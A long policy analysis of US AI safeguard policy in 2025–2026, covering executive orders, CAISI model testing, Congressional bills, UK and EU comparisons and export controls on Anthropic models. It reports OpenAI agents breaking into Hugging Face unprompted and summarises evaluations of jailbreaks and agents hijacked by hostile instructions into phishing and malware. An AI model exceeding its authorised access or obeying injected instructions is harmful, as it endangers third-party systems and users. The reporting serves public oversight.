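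NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove diversity and climate change from it. Regulatory burden can't explain these deletions, because no company has to follow the framework, so officials must have objected to the subjects themselves.

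NIST was still preparing the revised version in August 2026. The existing text lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", as a quality of trustworthy systems. Whether NIST keeps that passage depends on how broadly it reads the instruction about diversity, since a lender can measure bias in a credit model without having a diversity policy.

### Six candidate tests

Six questions fit at least part of this record:

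- Is the harm one of weapons, cyberattack or foreign advantage? (the harm test)
- Can an American developer decline the measure? (the consent test)
- Does it leave the release of new models on schedule? (the delay test)
- Does it strengthen the United States against China? (the rivalry test)
- Is it federal, and not a state's own rule? (the federal test)
- Can agencies do it with powers they already have? (the authority test)

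The harm and consent tests have the most direct support in official texts. Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a covered frontier model only because of its cyber capabilities, and the developer chooses whether to take part. The order is narrower than the harm test because it would exclude a model that gave unusual help with a pathogen but had no skill at hacking.

Critics of regulation care about delay, and Trump limited the government's early access to 30 days. But concern about delay cannot explain why Biden's reporting requirement ended, because it didn't delay any releases.

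The rivalry test is the closest of the six to the official standard of "dominance", but it is also the easiest to use in support of opposite policies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the clearest example. Steptoe reported that many people who work on AI and national security fear that these models help adversaries catch up. The Action Plan encourages open models in response to the same rivalry, because American ones might become the standard that the rest of the world builds on. Applying the test therefore requires a judgement about which effect is larger.

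Officials who dislike a patchwork of state rules care whether a measure is federal, though the Action Plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Being federal does not by itself protect a measure, since Trump dropped Biden's federal guidance on civil rights.

The Congressional Research Service describes federal policy as relying largely on voluntary benchmarks, partnerships and powers that agencies already hold. The June 2026 order brought no new money, and the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. On AI-assisted hacking, Trump likewise told the Attorney General to prioritise existing criminal laws. But civil-rights statutes are existing powers too, so whether a safeguard relies on existing powers doesn't explain which ones survived.

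With six tests and only seven subjects in the table, one could explain almost any outcome after the fact. Defending the reconstruction requires cases that differ on one test and agree on most of the others. Bias audits and developer reports come fairly close to being such a pair.

### Cyber testing, bias audits and developer reports

Evaluating models for hacking skill passes all six tests. The harm it addresses is cyberattack, developers can refuse, the review has a time limit, and federal agencies carry it out under powers they already have. By the Action Plan's reasoning, it also helps against China, because risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. But the Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary testing could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

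A bias audit compares an automated tool's results across groups of people. If a hiring program accepted 40% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified female applicants, an auditor would report the gap and look for its cause. Biden encouraged the regulators of housing finance and consumer lending to require, where possible, that firms check their lending models for bias, but he did not impose bias audits on business generally. He told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI, and the Agriculture Department to write guidance that would let states audit individual decisions about benefits.

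Trump removed the policies that supported this work. On 21 January 2025, in Executive Order 14173, he revoked the 1965 order that underpinned the Labor Department's main anti-discrimination programme for contractors. In April 2025, in Executive Order 14281, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, which forbid practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. Bias audits detect that kind of effect, so federal agencies lost much of their reason to ask for them. Trump could not repeal the anti-discrimination statutes, and rejected applicants can still sue under them.

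A voluntary federal guide to bias audits would not have delayed any release or required any new power. It would have failed the harm test because it concerned no weapon or foreign threat, and the rivalry test because it would not have strengthened the United States against China. That the administration dropped bias audits therefore seems to be good evidence that a safeguard needed a security rationale. But the administration opposes diversity policy in every field, so it might have dropped them even if it had no view about national security and AI.

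Content labelling helps a little to distinguish the two explanations. It also lacked a strong security rationale, and it lapsed even though Trump issued no order against watermarks. The harm test can explain that neglect, while hostility to diversity policy better explains the active repeal of civil-rights measures. The comparison is imperfect because labels are partly meant to counter misinformation, another subject the administration distrusts.

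Mandatory reporting by developers had a security rationale from the start. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out Biden's instruction. The Bureau argued that the information was vital to ensuring that AI could withstand cyberattacks and would carry limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have reported every quarter and answered the Bureau's follow-up questions. The Bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it.

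The proposal passed four of the six tests. It concerned weapons and cyberattack, it was federal, it used the existing Defense Production Act, and a company could release a model without waiting for a reply. Its effect on the race with China was arguable, since reporting took staff time but also let the government learn how well companies protect their model weights. It plainly failed only the consent test. In early 2025, then, a serious security rationale was not enough to save a reporting duty that was mandatory for American developers.

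By late 2026 Congress had reopened the question, with support from some of the companies. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules covering testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already introduced a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents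 "an imminent catastrophic risk".

Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to writing the harm test into law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its terms. Developers would have to test models and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could block a release only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only Commerce could seek to block a release, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

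Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access before release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Reviewers would check whether the AI could help with serious cyber threats or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

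These proposals list much the same dangers as the administration does. Their sponsors disagree with the administration mainly about consent. They also want developers to report incidents, whereas Biden required them to report their plans, security and test results even if nothing had gone wrong. Incident reports are easier to defend as a limited burden, but they come too late to warn officials about the first serious accident.

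Other members of Congress reject the narrow list. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which the Congressional Research Service cites, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The bill mainly addresses discrimination, as its title indicates.

The November elections made compulsory rules more likely but not certain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put the new Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cited a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was expanding the bill's incident reporting and might proceed without Obernolte. Because Trump will still be president, Crowell & Moring considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *United States*, a survey of frontier AI requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam,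 found in late November that none of the federal proposals had become law and that the firmer duties were in the states.

### Cases the tests predict badly

The federal law against sexual deepfakes is a serious problem for the reconstruction. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is compulsory and has nothing to do with weapons, hacking or China, yet the Action Plan praised it and called for "additional action", including a possible standard for detecting fake evidence in court.

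Biden's order had also addressed part of this subject, asking Commerce to study ways to stop generative AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The study was part of the labelling programme, which lapsed, but a criminal statute later dealt with these images.

Identifiable victims, support in both parties and the First Lady's campaign may have helped the law. It may also have helped that the duties fall on people who publish images and platforms that host them, and place little burden on the developers of frontier models. This suggests a narrower version of the consent test, in which the administration mainly resists compulsory duties on leading American developers.

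But even the narrower version has an exception. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The Commission required these reports for a purpose unrelated to national security, eight months after Trump cancelled reports that had a national security purpose. Protecting children evidently has political support of its own, and should probably be listed separately from security as a reason safeguards survive.

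Safeguards also survive in the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced M-24-10, Biden's memorandum on how agencies use AI, with M-25-21. The new memorandum still requires testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal when an agency uses AI for decisions that significantly affect people, including their civil rights or access to public services. It drops most of Biden's language about equity but keeps much of the procedure. Some supporters of deregulation favor testing military systems because an agency will use a tool more readily if it can rely on it. That reasoning explains the surviving procedure better than the harm test, which would not have predicted it.

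The tests also fail in the opposite direction, when a measure with an obvious security purpose is weakened because it costs American companies sales. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Officials who favour such sales argue that Chinese dependence on American chips is an advantage. The rivalry test can therefore justify either keeping the restriction or relaxing it, as it can with open-weight models.

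The administration also requires companies that sell to the government to provide "objective" language models, a new burden that none of the six tests would justify. This requirement and the deletions from NIST's framework suggest that cultural politics influences the choice of safeguards independently of security. The tests are a fair guide to what happens to measures against weapons and hacking, but the administration's position on the underlying subject is a better guide for measures about speech, diversity or children.

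### The United Kingdom

Britain made a similar name change before the United States did. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

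The announcement states the harm test unusually plainly and openly includes child protection. It created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute also passes the consent test, because it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on agreements with developers.

The British government had planned not to rely on consent alone. The King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's legislative plans, promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. No bill has followed. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed none, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Reluctance to burden developers has had much the same result in Britain as in the United States, although Britain had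 no reporting requirement to revoke.

Britain and the United States treat discrimination quite differently. British ministers removed bias from the security institute's work but left it with the Equality and Human Rights Commission and other existing regulators. The Equality Act 2010 still forbids indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, and the government has not told regulators to stop enforcing it. Sorting harms mostly determines which body deals with them in Britain, but in the United States it has also determined whether the federal government wants anyone to look for them.

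### The European Union

The European Union has been postponing parts of its AI Act, a binding law from 2024. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment delays the duties for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their developers will have to examine training data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight.

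The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order its withdrawal, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

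Europe's choices appear similar to America's, since the duties that deal most directly with discrimination have been postponed while those on the most powerful models have taken effect. The code of practice that developers can use to show compliance names four risks they must always assess: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of these are on or close to the administration's list. The amending law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so Europe, like the United States, has strengthened protection against sexual deepfakes while postponing other duties.

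The resemblance ends there. European legislators delayed the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards that companies need were late, and the duties remain in the law with later dates. The rules on powerful models fail the consent test outright, and they require companies to report incidents, a requirement Congress is still debating. The Act also keeps a duty to mark synthetic content, while the US federal equivalent has lapsed.

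The EU could hardly have used national security to decide which AI safeguards to keep, because its treaties leave national security to the member states and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European officials justify the rules on frontier models by public safety, fundamental rights and the working of the single market. A developer selling in both the United States and the EU may therefore run the same test of whether a model can help with biological weapons both as a voluntary contribution to American security and as a legal duty under European market law.

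## Government testing before release, and early access for defenders

American AI companies had been giving the government early access to their models for almost two years when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The order created another review system under different agencies. Much of the argument since has been about what the newer system adds and whether companies can really refuse it.

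### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements in August 2024 with the government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

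The agreements cover models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because a public model may refuse to help with an attack it is able to carry out, and someone may later find a jailbreak, a way to get past its refusals. Tests on these versions indicate what the model could do if that happened. Measuring how well the safeguards work takes a separate test of the finished product.

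Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which evaluators need when the test questions would reveal secrets.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. But NIST's figure seems to include tests done after release, and the announcement did not list the models, so outsiders cannot work out what share of new frontier models CAISI tested early enough to warn anyone.

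In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models that anyone could already download, all from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were larger. When testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions could divert agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. Some diverted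 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in the simulation.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be noise, and a company could use it to choose a model. But a determined attacker would try more than one technique, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often they could jailbreak an American model. CAISI also kept some of the benchmarks private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison. Since the DeepSeek models were already public, the evaluation gave defenders no head start.

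Agents are particularly hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). An evaluator has to examine every step to find a serious mistake along the way. That takes staff and money, and CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

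### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public.

R&D World (2026) collected results from the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Across all partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers.

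Mozilla's number is probably the most reliable, because its engineers had to understand each flaw well enough to repair it. The total of 10,000 counts what the model flagged, which is weaker evidence. All these figures come from organisations in Anthropic's programme.

In an outside check, the UK AI Security Institute found in April that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025. The institute also gave the model a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result is good evidence of a threat to weakly defended networks, but it does not show how the model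 would do against a well-defended one.

These results made AI-assisted hacking, until then a forecast, an immediate problem for the administration. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a response. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House cyber office was developing a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A White House official called talk of possible executive orders "speculation" and said any announcement would come from Trump.

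Anthropic had meanwhile introduced staged access without a government order. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, it announced an expansion from roughly 50 organisations to 200. OpenAI had also limited a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners. A critic of regulation could take this as evidence that companies will hold back dangerous models voluntarily. But another developer might choose differently, and a company choosing its own partners may overlook a water utility that is not a customer.

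### Ninety days or thirty

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to carry more weight in model evaluations. Sacks feared that testing would cause delays, whichever agency ran it. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, described the June order as a win for Cairncross and Bessent.

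Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, but the final version gave it up to 30. A law firm writing on Mondaq called the shorter period the most significant change in the final version and a compromise between the two factions.

The length of the review mattered because laboratories were releasing models so quickly. A tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a company could have had a newer model ready before officials finished a 90-day review of the old one. Sacks's concern about delay was therefore reasonable for the drafts. It is weaker for the final order, because its 30-day period is about three-fifths of the median gap and a developer can run its own final tests during that time.

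The faster pace also strengthens the case for early access. If a more capable model arrives every seven weeks, defenders have less time to fix the flaws that the previous model could find.

### A model's path through Executive Order 14409

Suppose that an American company is finishing Kestrel, an invented model with a strong ability to find software flaws, and decides to use the voluntary process in autumn 2026. Its path might look like this:

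| Date | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company asks whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model | None |
| 14 September | After a classified test, the NSA director designates it as one | None |
| 21 September | The company gives the government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| 21 October | Trusted partners receive access | None |
| 1 December | The company releases Kestrel to the public | None |

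Kestrel and the dates are invented, but the 30 days between government access and partner access are the maximum Trump set. Under the drafts that allowed 90 days, a review starting the same day could have kept Kestrel from partners until 20 December.

Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. Under the White House text, officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Kestrel's maker is not guaranteed to see its full results. A score above the threshold only makes Kestrel eligible for the next step. The order contains no pass mark for release and no penalty for a worrying result.

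In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. This slightly overstates the director's control over the benchmark, which three departments develop together. The director must also consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before making a determination. But their advice does not bind the director, and all three work for the president. No one outside the executive branch is in a position to find technical errors in the test.

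Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They are much less independent of the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors, but would do little to reassure a developer who suspected political pressure.

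The 30-day limit does not cover the time before designation. If the NSA spent two months on its benchmark, Kestrel's maker would have to wait or proceed without an answer. Once the government has the model, the company is entitled to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. The public needs the protections too, because the theft of Kestrel during its review would defeat the review's purpose.

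From 21 October, trusted partners can use Kestrel to look for flaws in their own systems. If an electricity company finds one in its control software, the software's maker has 41 days to repair it before the public can use Kestrel to search for the same flaw. Defenders gain most from this period, but the order sets no minimum length for it, so Kestrel's developer could release the model to the public one day after giving it to partners.

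Developers and the government are to choose the partners together, and Trump gave no criteria. The commentary on Mondaq advised companies that run critical infrastructure to approach the responsible agencies early if they wanted to be selected. A large bank can follow this advice more easily than a rural hospital, which may need the help more. A bank with early access can also repair its systems before its competitors repair theirs. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function. This would not require revealing the partners' names, which officials might have good reasons to keep secret, since a list could help attackers choose targets.

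Kestrel's maker could decline all these steps and release the model on 1 September. Reviews would leave gaps if major developers stayed out. The Congressional Research Service also raised the possibility that a review could be too short to identify the risks even when a developer takes part. A month should be enough for standard exercises, but it may not be enough to learn what skilled people can do with a new model after some practice.

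If officials told Kestrel's maker that it needed their approval, the company could point to section 3(c), which says that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing. The company could not enforce that clause in court, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights against the government (section 5(c)). Officials could also still restrict Kestrel under other laws, such as export controls, because section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers.

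### Repairs, defensive tools and prosecutions

Reporting a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Mythos's partners had more than 10,000 serious findings, so fixing them was likely to become the bottleneck. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form its clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary.

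Besides confirming flaws and distributing patches, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches so they do not interfere with one another and decide which repairs are most urgent. If Kestrel and a rival model found the same flaw in software used by hundreds of banks, for example, the software's maker could receive one confirmed report instead of several unconfirmed ones.

According to the commentary on Mondaq, the choice of the Treasury as lead agency signals a key role for the financial sector. The clearinghouse will also have to fit in with the arrangements other industries already have for sharing information about threats. Companies may hesitate to share it because some of their liability protection depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has repeatedly lapsed and come back under temporary extensions.

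CISA had the same 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems and to expand programmes that provide AI-enabled defensive tools. The tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The timing is awkward because officials had until 1 August to decide which models were covered. Small organisations may also lack the staff to act on what the tools find. A hospital with one computer technician, for example, would gain little from a list of 200 flaws without help fixing them.

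The order addresses the shortage of people and money only indirectly. It directs the Office of Personnel Management to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force programme. It also directs the White House budget office to find out whether existing grants could support work that uses AI to detect vulnerabilities.

The order relies on existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud to deal with AI-assisted intruders, and Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise them. These laws work against a criminal who tells an AI agent to steal passwords, but they are harder to apply when an agent breaks into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face a month after the order. For the main offence of unauthorised access, prosecutors would have to show that a person intended the break-in, and carelessness by the developer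 would not normally be enough.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Shortly after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times report. CAISI continued to test models internally. White House officials had already told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

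Some administration officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They had reason to think so, because CAISI tested unreleased models for cyber capabilities and its agreements provided for classified work. The order added a formal threshold and a government role in choosing partners, but Trump could have given both to CAISI. Instead, the NSA director makes the designation, and CAISI's parent agency has only a consultative role. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued the same week, also left CAISI out of a section on AI threats.

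White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that the entire administration was working closely together. She also praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She did not explain in either statement why the reports had to stop.

OpenAI defended CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company has an interest in keeping a familiar tester that cannot delay its products. But its argument about expertise is reasonable, because CAISI had spent almost two years building relationships with developers and learning how to test their models.

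In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became the unit's director, and his successor left after a few months. In November the Associated Press reported that the unit, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office.

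Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the unit more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders would have trouble telling whether officials had changed the findings. The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, and to a risk report he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

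There are good reasons to withhold some test results. A detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking skills could help an attacker or show a foreign government what to steal. This risk justifies delaying publication or leaving out details, but not withholding evaluations of models that people are already using. The UK institute, for example, publishes scores without attack instructions.

### The unpublished framework

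The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was finished but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Officials described it to invited companies on 4 August. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order had promised a threshold based on a cyber benchmark, which testers can measure. It is unclear from the reported definition whether the framework adds conditions to that threshold or describes it loosely.

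During the 30-day review, the framework reportedly limits which employees can use the model and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. Developers often change a model late in its preparation, so tests on a nearly finished version are more relevant, but they leave the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

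The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This is a serious gap if the aim is to give defenders a head start. A company can suspend access to a closed model or watch for misuse, but it cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the narrower scope in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. He is right about Chinese developers, but his argument does not justify excluding American companies that plan to release open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House,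 warned that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found in September that the framework also lacks a process for companies to report incidents publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. The July attack on Hugging Face was such an incident.

Even the companies involved are unsure what the text says. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August briefing (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Both reports could be accurate if the companies saw a draft but not the final version. Axios later reported that companies had sent back edits to a draft and were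 essentially relying on memory.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models "baffling", according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). He argued that secret, voluntary rules could not regulate such an important technology. In the administration's defence, the June order does not require it to publish the framework and does require the benchmarking process to be classified. But Constantin noted that the framework itself is not classified. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not cover rules about who may apply, how long each step takes or how a company can dispute a result.

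The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that industry sources worried that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Officials had told companies of plans to hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There appear to have been no reports of its publication by early December. When officials met the leading developers on 3 December, they discussed the voluntary accord of September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

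### Whether voluntary review works as licensing

Conner's title describes the framework as a "de facto" licensing system. Thierer used the same phrase in August and told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Yet Biden required reports by law, while Trump's framework is voluntary.

The June order does not require developers to get permission or set any penalty, so critics who say it pressures them need other evidence. Their best example is the government's use of export controls that month against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials and Anthropic then worked on the models' security before the models became available again. The controls could not have been punishment for refusing to use the framework, because it did not exist yet, but the episode gave other developers a good reason to accept an early review.

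Companies also face less dramatic pressure to participate. A large laboratory that sells to federal agencies, for example, has much to lose by refusing. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". The commentary on Mondaq warned that participation could prove "closer to de facto" because of the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

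Other developers have much less to lose. Chinese companies have no reason to cooperate, the framework leaves out open models, and many companies with less advanced systems expect not to be included. This helps reconcile the criticism that developers can refuse the review with the criticism that they cannot. The review may be practically compulsory for a few large American companies, but it has no effect on developers over whom the government has little influence.

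In reply, the administration can cite section 3(c) and the opening of the order, where Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It can also point out that a company's wish for good relations with the government doesn't create a legal duty. That is a fair answer to the claim that a licensing system already exists, but a less persuasive one to Thierer's complaint about arbitrariness, because a company cannot judge what might happen if it refuses when the rules are secret.

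Critics disagree about the remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable rules and objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work" (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Representative Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer is unlikely to welcome a stricter system, but publishing the rulebook would answer part of his objection as well as theirs.

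The clearest evidence of whether the review amounts to licensing would come from a company that openly declined it and then released a highly capable cyber model. If the government took no action against the company, the review would seem voluntary in practice as well as formally. No major American developer is publicly known to have tried this.

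## Export controls used to withdraw a released model

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to restrict two AI models that Anthropic, an American company, had already released. Agencies were still designing the order's voluntary review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lutnick restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

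### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the workaround. According to David Sacks, as relayed by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.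 The Atlantic Council cites a similar account from an anonymous senior White House official, who told Politico that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

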